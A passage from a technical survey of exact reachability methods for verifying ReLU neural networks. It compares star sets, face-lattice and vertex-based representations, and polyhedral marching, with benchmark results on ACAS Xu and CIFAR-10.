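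⟨c, V, P̄₁⟩ ∪ ⟨c, V, P̄₂⟩ ∪ … ∪ ⟨c, V, P̄ₖ⟩.

Each star in this union combines the constraints found at the output with the centre and basis of the input.

This is the general method of tracing back in other notation. Suppose U is the half-space aᵀy + e ≤ 0. Intersecting it with the j-th output star adds the constraint

(aᵀVⱼ)α + (aᵀcⱼ + e) ≤ 0.

With α = x, Vⱼ = M and cⱼ = d, this is the traced inequality from the transformation tuple. The same proof shows that the union is exactly the set of unsafe inputs.

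In the theorem, the intersection of an output star with U is a single star, which is correct only if U is a polytope. Tran and colleagues define safety by a list of inequalities that the output must satisfy. If there is more than one inequality, U is a union of half-spaces, and each half-space needs its own set of stars. The argument also depends on exact steps, because their over-approximate star adds a new coefficient for each switching neuron, so its constraints no longer describe inputs alone.

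### Two pieces of the example as stars

In the two-neuron network, the input star has c = 0, V equal to the identity, and the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The calculation is the same as with the tuple, and c stays zero.

| | h₁ and h₂ on | h₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints added by the splits | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 |
| V after the ReLUs | [1 1; 1 −1] | [1 1; 0 0] |
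| V at the output | [2 0; 0 2] | [1 1; 1 1] |
| Unsafe constraint, from y₁ ≥ 1.5 | 2α₁ ≥ 1.5 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 |

The star with only h₁ active maps to a line segment because both rows of its V are the same, but its P is still the full triangle of inputs.

With the unsafe constraint added, that star has seven constraints: four from the input square, two from the splits and one from U. Three of them, α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ ≤ α₂ and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5, are enough to define the same unsafe triangle as before. The other four are redundant, but the algorithm has no step that removes them.

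### First results on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared their exact star method with Reluplex and the polyhedron method on 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, all of them safe. The star and polyhedron methods ran on the same 90 cores of a rented server, so the test compares the two representations fairly. The star method took between 6 seconds and 25 minutes. The polyhedron method hit its one-hour limit in 7 of the 17 cases, and the star method was on average more than 70 times faster.

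The star method was 18.9 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the comparison is hard to interpret because Reluplex doesn't use parallel hardware. For property 3 on network N₂,₈, Reluplex needed 653 seconds. The star method needed 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on ninety, so its advantage over Reluplex came from the extra cores.

The demonstration of the theorem kept the inputs of property 3 on the same network and counted an output as unsafe if the clear-of-conflict score was at least 15.8 and the strong-right score was at most 15.09. The reachable set had 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe set. Building the complete counter input set from those 60 took 0.99 seconds. As with the face-lattice method, computing the pieces takes almost all of the work.

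The exact method did much worse on handwritten-digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs. The aim was to find how far all the pixels could vary before the classification might change. For the smallest network, with 140 neurons, the method proved that the classification stays the same when each (normalised) pixel value changes by up to 0.0058, but it ran out of memory for larger changes. On the other four networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it exceeded the one-hour limit.

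### The price of a star

A star has no list of corners, so finding the range of values entering a neuron means solving two linear programs for each neuron and each star. The smallest value entering neuron i is c[i] plus the minimum of V[i]α over P, and the largest is c[i] plus the maximum. In an ACAS Xu network, each program has only five variables, however wide the layer is. The constraint list starts with ten bounds on the inputs and grows by one only when a neuron switches and splits the star.

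Tran and colleagues show that, in the worst case, checking a network with N neurons can require solving 2ᴺ feasibility problems, each with N + p + s constraints, where p is the number of constraints on the input and s the number in the safety property. Even an ordinary ACAS Xu instance can have hundreds of thousands of stars, so the time per star matters a great deal.

### Making each star cheaper

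Bak and colleagues' program, nnenum, goes through the same pieces as the original method but spends less time on each. They measured every change on the 180 instances of ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4, using a six-core laptop and allowing ten minutes per instance. In the table below, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the second way of shrinking the box replaces the first. The last two columns are for network N₁,₁, which satisfies both properties, so the program has to go through every piece.

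| Change | Instances solved | Property 3, seconds | Property 1, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer order | 90 | 561 | over 600 |
| Depth-first order | 124 | 526 | over 600 |
| Minimum and maximum instead of copies | 131 | 232 | 399 |
| Stored sample point | 147 | 116 | 166 |
| Zonotope bounds | 147 | 80 | 159 |
| Ranges for the whole layer at once | 152 | 58 | 129 |
| Box shrunk by linear programs | 157 | 103 | 65 |
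| Box shrunk by geometry | 166 | 58 | 50 |
| Twelve threads | 180 | 12 | 10 |

The original method finishes one layer for all stars before starting the next, which is close to a breadth-first search. A depth-first search always continues with the star that is furthest through the network. It keeps fewer stars in memory, and it can reach an unsafe output early and stop. The 34 additional instances it solved are all violations of property 2. On safe instances, it took about as long as the original method.

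The next change is to decide whether a neuron switches by computing the minimum and maximum of its value, which avoids copying the star. The baseline made two copies, constrained the neuron's value to be at least zero in one and at most zero in the other, and tested both for emptiness. Tran and colleagues had already recommended this change without measuring its effect. On N₁,₁, it more than halved the time for property 3.

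Often one of the two linear programs is unnecessary. The algorithm can carry a sample point along with each star, passing it through the same maps. If the sample gives neuron i a positive value, the maximum must be positive, so only the minimum needs to be computed. If the minimum is at least zero, the neuron is on throughout the star, and if it is negative, the star needs a split. After a split, the point found with the opposite sign becomes the sample for the other half.

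Zonotope bounds can be computed without linear programs. The program keeps a box that contains P, with limits lⱼ ≤ αⱼ ≤ uⱼ, and uses the star's own c and V. To maximise c[i] + V[i]α over the box, it sets αⱼ to uⱼ where the entry of V[i] is positive and to lⱼ where it is negative. To minimise it, the program swaps the two limits. Because the box contains P, a neuron that doesn't switch over the box can't switch over the star. The program solves a linear program only when the box doesn't determine the sign. The result stays exact because the box only rules out splits that could not happen. Using the box didn't increase the number of instances solved within the time limit, but it cut the time on many of them.

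The program also saves work by computing the ranges of all neurons in a layer immediately after the affine map. If a neuron doesn't switch over a star, it won't switch over either half after an earlier neuron splits the star, so the program doesn't need to compute its range again in that layer. It does compute some extra ranges, because neurons that might switch need a new range in each half.

The box becomes less useful if it stays the same while P shrinks. Bak and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the box after each split. One solves two linear programs per coefficient to find the smallest box around P. The other uses only the newest constraint and simple geometry to calculate how far that constraint cuts into the box. In the two-neuron example, the piece with both neurons on satisfies α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0, and adding these gives α₁ ≥ 0. The linear programs would find this limit,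 but the geometric method would miss it because neither constraint alone rules out α₁ = −1. The geometric method still performed better on ACAS Xu. On property 3, solving the linear programs took more time than the smaller box saved.

Finally, twelve threads share the work, passing stars to any thread that runs out of work. With this change, nnenum solved all 180 instances in under ten minutes each, the slowest in 408 seconds. Bak and colleagues call it the first method to do so. In a separate test, network N₄,₂ with property 2 had 484,555 paths. Analyzing them took 655 seconds on one thread of the laptop and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server.

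nnenum is faster than NNV because it spends less time on each path. Both report 338,600 paths on property 9, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88. Neurify, which repeatedly refines interval bounds, was usually faster than nnenum when it finished, but it left seven of the 180 instances unsolved. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their changes to this one benchmark, and they think enumeration is the wrong approach for large image networks.

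These times are for reaching a verdict, and nnenum stops at the first unsafe output when a property is violated. Computing the full unsafe input region takes longer because every piece has to be checked. The times for property 1 give a good estimate of how long. Property 1 has the same input set as property 2, and all 45 networks satisfy it, so nnenum never stopped early. On the six networks that also satisfy property 2, the times for the two properties are within a second of each other. Computing the complete unsafe region for property 2 should therefore take about as long as the verdict on property 1, which took between 10 and 408 seconds per network and about 78 minutes for all 45. Depth-first order would save almost no time here, but the savings on linear programs would all still apply.

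### Other piecewise-linear activations

The ReLU step generalises directly to other piecewise linear activation functions. The analysis cuts the star wherever the function changes slope or jumps, then applies the function's own affine rule to c[i] and V[i] on each part. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, worked this out for four functions. Earlier star-set tools already supported some of them, but without a complete description.

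| Activation | Stars from one neuron | Rule for V[i] and c[i] |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU: x if positive, otherwise γx with 0 < γ < 1 | up to 2 | negative side: multiply both by γ |
| Hard tanh: x, held between limits p and q | up to 3 | below p: V[i] = 0, c[i] = p; above q: V[i] = 0, c[i] = q; between: no change |
| Hard sigmoid: 0 up to p, 1 from q on, a straight line between | up to 3 | outside: V[i] = 0, c[i] = 0 or 1; between: divide both by q − p, then subtract p/(q − p) from c[i] |
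| Unit step: one constant on each side of a threshold | up to 2 | V[i] = 0, c[i] = the constant on that side |

None of these rules changes the coefficients, so the theorem on counter inputs also holds for these networks. A network of N hard-tanh neurons could have up to 3ᴺ pieces, compared with up to 2ᴺ for a ReLU network of the same size.

Because the unit step is not continuous, including the boundary in both halves of a split would add outputs that the network never produces. One of the two inequalities therefore has to be strict, which is not necessary with ReLU.

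Antal and colleagues also point out that exact steps work unchanged when the input set is unbounded. So far this is only theory, because their C++ implementation accepts only bounded sets.

### Star-set tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools cover many more kinds of network, but mostly without exact sets. The home page of VeriVITAL's *NNV* tool lists 48 layer types as of 2026. The tool supports recurrent networks, graph networks and vision transformers, and offers variants of the star for images, video and graphs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) confirms that NNV can still construct the complete set of counterexample inputs, but only in its exact mode. For larger networks, NNV's developers have added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

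The exact mode requires every layer to be linear or piecewise linear, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, describes exact stars as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) adapts stars to graphs and uses them to over-approximate the outputs. The tool nnenum combines exact star sets with several levels of approximation, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). It entered ten benchmarks that year, including ACAS Xu.

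*StarV*, a newer Python tool that Tran, Choi and colleagues presented in 2025, saves memory on images by storing the basis as a sparse matrix. This let it verify VGG16, a large image classifier, against changes to 3,000 pixels in just over two hours. The final set had 4,871 coefficients. Exact steps never add coefficients, so the set was an over-approximation.

StarV's other addition is the ProbStar, a star whose coefficients α follow a normal distribution. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar's probability as the probability that Cα ≤ d. Because α still stands for the input, the probability of an unsafe star is the probability that a random input falls in that unsafe piece. Adding these probabilities over all unsafe pieces gives the probability that the network violates the property.

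For property 2 on network N₁,₆, StarV computed 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe, far more than the 104 unsafe polytopes that Yang and colleagues found for N₁,₂. StarV took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores and NNV took 13,740 seconds, while nnenum found a single counterexample in 1.6 seconds. For property 3 on N₁,₇, all 500 output sets were unsafe and the violation probability equals the probability of the whole input set, so the network violates the property everywhere in that set.

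However, the probability for N₁,₆ looks doubtful. StarV computes it as about 9 in a million, which would mean about 90 violations in ten million random inputs. Tran, Choi and colleagues also report a sampling estimate of only 4 in ten million. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Either the sampling was faulty or errors built up in the sum over 80,621 very small probabilities. The polytopes themselves may still be correct.

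## How do vertices and faces keep the link to the input?

When a set is stored by its corners, a verifier can find the range of values entering a neuron without linear programming, by computing the value at each corner and taking the smallest and largest. Finding the same range on a star takes two linear programs. The input box of an ACAS Xu network has 32 corners and the first layer has 50 neurons, so one matrix multiplication gives all 1,600 values needed to find the layer's ranges.

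Splitting a set is harder because each half needs its own list of corners, and some of these are new points where the hyperplane crosses an edge of the old polytope. A list of corners doesn't show which pairs are joined by edges, so vertex-based methods usually also store how the faces fit together. To trace outputs back, these methods can store every corner twice, once in the input space and once at the current layer.

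### Where the new corners come from

Write s(v) for the value entering the neuron at corner v. If an edge joins a corner u with s(u) > 0 to a corner v with s(v) < 0, the value reaches zero at

p = u + t(v − u), where t = s(u) / (s(u) − s(v)).

Both halves have these crossing points and the old corners with s = 0 among their corners. The positive half also has the old corners with s > 0, and the negative half has those with s < 0.

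A program could split a set without knowing its edges by joining every positive corner to every negative one. The extra points would belong to both halves, so the sets would still be correct, but the lists of points would grow quickly. For example, a hyperplane that halves a five-dimensional box parallel to one of its facets crosses 16 edges but separates 256 pairs of corners. Missing an edge is worse, because a half that lacks a corner is too small, and the program may then report an unsafe network as safe.

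### The face lattice

The face lattice of a polytope lists all its faces, from corners and edges up to the polytope itself, and records which faces contain which others. A square has nine faces (four corners, four edges and the square itself), and a tetrahedron has 15. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) represents a set as ⟨L, V⟩, where L is the face lattice and V holds the coordinates of the corners. An affine map changes V but not L.

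Their example of a split is a tetrahedron with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a plane that separates corner 1 from the other three. The split takes four steps:

1. Find the faces that the plane cuts, starting with the edges. An edge counts as cut if one end is positive and the other negative, which here gives the edges 12, 13 and 14. From each cut edge, follow the lattice upwards to the faces that contain it. This gives three of the four triangles and the tetrahedron itself.
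2. Create the new faces. Each cut face meets the plane in a face one dimension lower, so the three edges give three new corners, the three triangles give three new edges, and the tetrahedron gives one new triangle.
3. Divide the old lattice. Starting from the positive corners, collect every face above them, and do the same from the negative corners. A cut face appears in both collections.
4. Merge the new faces into each collection. The positive half becomes a smaller tetrahedron with 15 faces, and the negative half becomes a solid with six corners and 21 faces.

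Two lemmas support the first two steps. First, if a hyperplane meets a face, it also meets every face containing that face, since any shared point belongs to the containing face too. Second, if face F lies in face G, then the part of F on the hyperplane lies in the part of G on the hyperplane. These parts are the new faces, so the program can copy their containment record from the old faces without any geometric computation.

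Yang and colleagues say that the upward search finds every cut face, but the first lemma only shows that the faces the search finds meet the hyperplane. The rest of the argument uses the fact that the edges of a polytope form a connected network. Inside any face with vertices on both sides of the hyperplane, a path of edges therefore leads from a positive vertex to a negative one. If no vertex lies exactly on the hyperplane, the sign must change along one of those edges, and the search will find the face from that edge.

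### When the cut passes through a corner

The two-neuron example violates that condition twice. The input square has corners A = (1, 1), B = (−1, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (1, −1). The value entering the first neuron, x₁ + x₂, is 2 at A, −2 at C, and 0 at B and D. Both signs occur, so the square needs a split. But every edge has one end at B or D, so no edge runs from a positive corner to a negative one. Applied literally, the rule in step 1 gives no cut edge, so the search cannot start.

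The earlier 2020 face-lattice paper by Yang and colleagues uses a looser rule that also counts an edge as cut if one of its ends lies on the hyperplane. All four edges of the square then count as cut, and the program has to detect that AB and BC meet the line at the same point, B. The correct result has no new corners, just two triangles, ABD and BCD, that share the new edge BD.

On triangle ABD, the value entering the second neuron, x₁ − x₂, is 0 at A, −2 at B and 2 at D. Only edge BD has ends of opposite sign, and the value reaches 0 halfway along it (t = ½), at a new corner O = (0, 0). The new edge joins O to A, an existing corner where the value is already 0, so a program that only joined new corners to each other would miss this edge. Both neurons are on in triangle AOD, and only h₁ is on in triangle ABO.

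Such coincidences are unlikely in a trained network with only affine and ReLU layers, but they are common in convolutional networks because max pooling often compares outputs that ReLU has set to exactly zero.

### The facet-vertex incidence matrix

A face lattice stores more than a split needs. The facet-vertex incidence matrix (FVIM) has one row per facet and one column per vertex, and an entry is 1 if the vertex lies on the facet and 0 otherwise. For a three-dimensional box, it has six rows and eight columns. The matrix determines all the other faces, because every face smaller than the polytope is the intersection of the facets that contain it. Like the lattice, it stays the same under an affine map. Yang and colleagues use it in their work on repair, and *Veritex* lets the user choose between the two structures. *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous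 Systems* (Yang, 2022) builds both exact and faster approximate analysis on them.

For the input square, the matrix is

| Facet | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| top, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| left, x₁ = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bottom, x₂ = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two corners form an edge exactly when no third corner lies on every facet that contains both. A and B share only the top facet, and no other corner lies on it, so AB is an edge. A and C share no facet, so no facet excludes the other corners, and AC is a diagonal.

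With the edges known, a split changes the matrix as follows:

1. For each edge with ends of opposite sign, add a column for the new corner. It has a 1 in every row where both ends have a 1, since a point inside an edge lies on exactly the facets that contain the edge.
2. Add a row for the cutting hyperplane, with a 1 for each new corner and each old corner that lies on it.
3. Copy the matrix. Delete the negative corners' columns from one copy and the positive corners' columns from the other.
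4. In each copy, delete any row whose 1s all appear in another row. Such a row no longer describes a facet. If two rows are identical, keep one.

In the example, the first split adds no columns and one row, for the diagonal, with a 1 at B and D. Deleting C's column leaves the left facet with a 1 only at B, which also lies on the top facet, so its row goes. The bottom facet goes for the same reason. Triangle ABD is left with three rows:

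| Facet | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| top | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| diagonal, x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second split adds a column for O, whose only 1 is in the diagonal's row. It then adds a row for x₁ − x₂ = 0, with 1s at O and A. Corners on the cutting line need no special treatment here, because the new row has a 1 for each of them and both copies keep them.

Simple polytopes, in which every corner lies on as few facets as possible, allow a quicker edge test. Two corners of a d-dimensional simple polytope form an edge exactly when they share d − 1 facets, so the program only needs to count shared facets. However, splits don't always leave a polytope simple. For example, a plane through one corner of a cube can leave that corner on four facets instead of three. In five dimensions, the dimension of ACAS Xu, a non-simple polytope can have a square face that lies on four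 facets, and opposite corners of the square then pass the test without forming an edge. Such a false edge adds unnecessary points, which the slower test avoids, but it doesn't change the set, by the argument about joining too many corners.

Some methods, such as the one in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023), work with corners and edges instead of facets. Edges are easier to lay out in memory because an edge of a bounded set always has two ends, while a higher-dimensional face can have any number of facets. When a hyperplane cuts a two-dimensional face, it crosses two of the face's edges, and the new edge joins the two crossing points. To find these pairs of crossed edges, the method lists the two-dimensional faces around each cut edge and matches edges that share a face. This avoids comparing all cut edges with each other, which would take memory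 that grows with the square of their number. The method identifies each face by its sign vector, which records whether the face lies on the positive side, the negative side or the boundary of each neuron. The rule of two crossed edges assumes that the hyperplane misses the corners. In triangle ABD, the second split passes through a corner and so crosses only one edge.

### Two lists of corners

The transformation tuple and the star both store the affine function of a piece explicitly. A vertex method can store it as a second list of corners. Let v₁, …, vₖ be the corners of an input piece and w₁, …, wₖ the points they map to at the current layer, in the same order. Every input x in the piece is a weighted average of the corners,

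x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ,

with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. An affine function preserves weighted averages, so x maps to λ₁w₁ + … + λₖwₖ, with the same weights. The two lists together therefore contain the whole map. If the piece has full dimension, one could even solve for its matrix and vector.

An affine layer changes only the second list. A split adds a new corner to both lists. The program computes t from the values at the current layer, then places the new corner that fraction of the way along the edge in each list. *SyReNN* (2021), a tool that splits two-dimensional input sets, uses this formula to place new input corners. It needs neither a lattice nor a matrix, because listing a polygon's corners in order around the boundary is enough to identify its edges.

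An unsafe half-space works like one more neuron. On the piece ABO of the example, where only h₁ is on, the lists are

| Corner of the piece | Output | y₁ − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.5 |
| B = (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1.5 |
| O = (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.5 |

The boundary of the unsafe set crosses edges AB and AO, each at a fraction t = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = ¼ of the way from A. The crossing points are (0.5, 1) on AB and (0.75, 0.75) on AO. With A, they form the same unsafe triangle that the traced inequality gave, but the program finds it without constructing that inequality.

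Yang and colleagues justify the method by saying that the corners of a linear region and the corners of its output set correspond one to one. This is true if the affine function maps different points of the region to different outputs, but ReLU networks often flatten a region. In the table, B and O both map to (0, 0). On the region with both neurons off, all three corners map to (0, 0), so the output set is a single point, and the triangle of inputs can't be recovered from it. A corner of the region can also map to a point of the image that isn't a corner. If a neuron computes x₁ + x₂ over the square, the image is the segment from −2 to 2, and both B and D map to 0.

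A correspondence between labelled points does survive. The program has to keep three entries for the both-off piece, even though their coordinates at the current layer agree, as well as entries that are no longer corners of the image. The lattice or matrix then describes the faces of the input piece, whatever the shape of the image. Yang and colleagues do keep the full lattice when a layer maps a set to fewer dimensions. The FVIM must also describe the input piece, which is full-dimensional, because the repair paper defines the FVIM only for full-dimensional polytopes and the flattened image may not be one.

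The range check is still exact if the redundant entries are kept. The image is the set of all weighted averages of the listed points, so its smallest and largest values are the smallest and largest in the list.

### A vertex method without a record of faces

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store only the corners at the current layer and recompute the edges each time. Their algorithm, EPNM (Exact Polytope Network Mapping), checks whether the midpoint of each pair of corners is also a weighted average of corners in which at least one of the pair has zero weight. If it is, the two corners do not form an edge. The test is correct, but it requires solving a small optimisation problem for every pair, and storing corners was supposed to avoid optimisation. For a five-dimensional box, EPNM solves 496 of these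 problems to find 80 edges.

EPNM also handles all the neurons of a layer at once. It adds the points where edges cross the neurons' hyperplanes, adds the origin if the set contains it, and sorts the points into groups by sign pattern. It then applies ReLU to each group and deletes the points that are no longer corners. These deletions keep the lists short but would break a pairing with input corners. On the both-off piece, for example, only one of the three points would remain.

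A more basic problem is that the points where edges cross hyperplanes are enough for one hyperplane but not for several at once. Take the input square again, with three neurons that receive x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5. The third is always on. The other two are both on in the small square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Of these corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on edges of the large square, and (1, 1) is one of its corners. But (0, 0) is inside the large square, where the boundaries of two neurons cross, so no edge passes through it. It maps to (0, 0, 5), which is not the origin of the layer's space, so the check for the origin doesn't add it either. EPNM, as written, therefore replaces the small square with a triangle of half its area. The input (0.1, 0.1) gives the output (0.1, 0.1, 5.2), which is in none of the sets the algorithm returns.

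The same gap affects APNM, a companion algorithm that Zago and colleagues present as an over-approximation. It replaces each layer's output with the smallest convex set containing the computed points. If four neurons receive x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ from the same square, their outputs add up to at least 1 at every computed point, and therefore throughout the convex set. The input (0, 0) makes all four outputs zero, so the set leaves out a reachable output and is not an over-approximation.

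Zago and colleagues report that EPNM outperformed earlier methods on ACAS Xu, especially other reachability methods. An ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons, so two boundaries can easily cross inside a piece. Unless the code does more than the published algorithm, it can lose part of a set at such crossings. That leaves less to compute in later layers and can cause it to miss violations, so its running times aren't comparable with those of an exact method. Splitting on one neuron at a time and updating the edges after each split fixes this. After the split at x₁ = 0, the new boundary is an edge, and the split at x₂ = 0 crosses it at (0, 0).

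### The cost of high-dimensional inputs

Storing corners is practical only when few inputs vary. The table gives the size of each record for a box before any splits.

| Inputs that vary | Corners | Facets | Entries in the FVIM | Faces in the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 320 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 20,480 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 41,943,040 | 3,486,784,401 |

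The lattice grows fastest. A box in d dimensions has 3ᵈ faces, and the lattice must also store the links between them (810 for the five-dimensional box). Yang and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the lattice becomes complicated for high-dimensional polytopes. The FVIM grows more slowly, but it still needs a column for each of the 2ᵈ corners. A star needs only 40 inequalities to describe the 20-dimensional box. For a handwritten-digit classifier in which all 784 pixels vary, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners, too many for any vertex method to list.

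Splits add corners too, but the number of corners grows much more slowly when the input dimension is fixed. By McMullen's upper bound theorem, a five-dimensional polytope with n facets has at most (n − 3)(n − 4) corners. An ACAS Xu piece bounded by all ten input limits and all 300 neurons could therefore have up to 93,942 corners. A piece usually has far fewer facets than this because many of its inequalities are redundant.

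Network width matters much less than the number of inputs, because each piece keeps the dimension of the input set. A wider layer only adds coordinates to each image point and hyperplanes to check. Vertex methods are therefore usable on large networks if the question concerns only a few inputs.

### Convolutional networks and max pooling

Yang and colleagues used this to analyse image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers in all. Their exact tests vary only the three colour values of a single pixel, so the input set is a three-dimensional box with eight corners. A convolutional layer is an affine map, so it changes only the coordinates of the image points. As nnenum does with stars, the program first checks all neurons in a layer. When it splits a set, it passes on to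 the two halves only the neurons that switch between on and off within that set.

Max pooling requires a different kind of split. A pooling unit takes four numbers and outputs the largest, so its output is affine wherever the same entry is largest. The boundaries between these regions lie on the six hyperplanes xᵢ = xⱼ. After splitting on one of these hyperplanes, the program drops the smaller entry from the image points on each side and keeps the input corners unchanged. Tracing back then works as it does for ReLU, because dropping a coordinate is an affine map.

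Suppose the two-neuron example ended with a unit that outputs the larger of h₁ and h₂. On the piece AOD, where both neurons are on, h₁ − h₂ is 2 at A and −2 at D. It is 0 at O because both neurons output zero there. The split therefore crosses the edge AD at (1, 0) and passes through the corner O. Such ties mean that the method must correctly handle corners that lie on the cutting hyperplane.

Pooling by pairs also makes some unnecessary cuts. Finding the largest of four entries this way takes three comparisons, which can divide the set into eight parts, although only four affine functions are possible. For example, if x₄ is the largest, the program may divide the set according to which of the other three is second largest. Yang and colleagues give a bound of 2³ⁿ output sets for a layer with n pooling units, compared with 4ⁿ choices of which entries are largest.

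The test of the exact method used 100 CIFAR-10 images. In each image, the three channels of one sensitive pixel could vary by up to ε. The time limit was one hour per image. The baseline was the exact mode of NNV, which uses stars.

| ε | Face lattice: safe | Unsafe | Timed out | Total seconds | NNV exact: safe and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 5,241 | 77 and 22, in 27,335 seconds |
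| 0.05 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 7,549 | 3 and 5, then out of memory |
| 0.10 | 13 | 83 | 4 | 16,135 | no results |
| 0.15 | 5 | 87 | 8 | 22,835 | no results |

The paper's text says that the method verified all the images within the time limit, but its table lists 12 timeouts at the two larger values of ε. The method still has a large advantage over NNV, which ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB. Four over-approximating tools did well at ε = 0.01, each proving 75 to 77 images safe. At ε = 0.05, the best of them, RefinePoly, proved 10 safe and took 186,558 seconds, about 25 times as long as the exact method. DeepZono was faster than the exact method, at 2,077 seconds, but proved none safe. Exact enumeration is a reasonable choice even for a convolutional network when only three inputs can change. The test doesn't show how the method would perform if an attacker could change the whole image.

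### Splitting only on selected neurons

The number of sets still grows quickly with ε. On one CIFAR-10 image, exact analysis produced 42,931 sets at ε = 0.02 and 2,722,864 at ε = 0.10, at roughly 1,000 sets per second. Yang and colleagues therefore added a faster variant that follows only some of the sets. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the gradient of the network's output with respect to the value entering the neuron, and selects a fixed fraction from the top. When a neuron's switch splits a set, the program keeps both parts if the neuron was selected, and otherwise keeps only the part with more vertices. For max pooling, it discards the part where an unselected entry is larger, or the part with fewer vertices if neither entry is selected.

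Every remaining set is the exact image of its input piece, so the result is an under-approximation. It can't prove that a network is safe, but any unsafe output it contains can be traced back to real unsafe inputs through the paired corners.

With 1% of neurons selected, the analysis at ε = 0.10 took 5.2 seconds instead of 2,930 and produced 143 sets, about 1/19,000 of the exact total. Selecting 20% took 24 seconds and produced 11,445 sets. In Yang and colleagues' plots, even the sparsest selection traces the outline of the exact reachable set fairly well, but they don't measure how much of the set it covers. The number of corners is also a weak guide to which half matters, because a plane parallel to one face of a cube cuts it into two pieces with eight corners each, however thin one piece is.

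The variant is better suited to finding misclassified images. The search starts with one pixel, computes a partial reachable set for it, and moves to the perturbed image closest to the boundary between two classes. It repeats this with other pixels until the classification changes or time runs out. Yang and colleagues tested the search on 400 CIFAR-10 images and on 200 images with VGG16, a large classifier that StarV later verified against some changes. Processing each pixel took about 2 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network and 25 on VGG16. Changing a few pixels was enough to alter the classification of the CIFAR-10 images, but VGG16 needed more. Yang and colleagues attribute this to VGG16's larger images and deeper architecture.

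They also used reachable sets to compare training methods, measuring how far the output scores could move when the most sensitive pixel of an aeroplane image varied by up to 1. The average movement was 0.040 for ordinary training and 0.034 for defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. It was 0.012 for training on deliberately perturbed images and 0.010 for TRADES, a method that balances accuracy against robustness. The distillation result fits earlier findings that distillation makes a network's weaknesses harder for gradient-based attacks to find but doesn't remove them. Computing the outputs directly doesn't depend on an attack succeeding, but this comparison covers only one pixel per image and one class.

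## Can linear regions be found without going layer by layer?

Layer-by-layer methods build up the pieces by passing sets through the network and splitting them. Another approach computes one complete piece from a single input and then moves on to its neighbours. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) introduced an algorithm of this kind for robots that use neural networks for perception or control. The algorithm describes every piece in input coordinates from the start, so tracing outputs back to inputs needs no extra record. Other tools save work by examining only a line or a plane through the input space, where the pieces are intervals or polygons.

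### From one input to a whole piece

RPM takes the following steps:

1. Run the network on one input and read off the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the piece with this pattern, together with its affine function.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. Those that remain correspond to the facets of the piece.
4. For each facet that comes from a neuron, find the activation pattern on the other side, and put it on a waiting list unless it has already come up.
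5. Take a pattern from the waiting list and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

The first input should lie inside a piece, not on a boundary. In the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, a search starting at 0 would get a pattern that holds only at 0.

Step 2 needs no optimisation, because fixing the pattern reduces it to multiplying matrices.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. To test an inequality aᵀx ≤ b, the program leaves it out and maximises aᵀx subject to the remaining inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the remaining inequalities already imply the one being tested, and the program can drop it. The program must remove duplicates first. If two neurons give the same inequality, each copy makes the other look redundant, so testing every inequality against the full list would delete both.

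In the worst case, this takes one linear program per inequality, or 310 for an ACAS Xu piece (300 neurons and ten bounds on the inputs). Vincent and Schwager reduce the number by first computing the smallest box around the piece. An inequality that holds strictly everywhere in the box can't define a facet. In their experience, this finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities. For ACAS Xu, computing the box takes ten linear programs, so a typical piece would need perhaps 40 or 50 in total.

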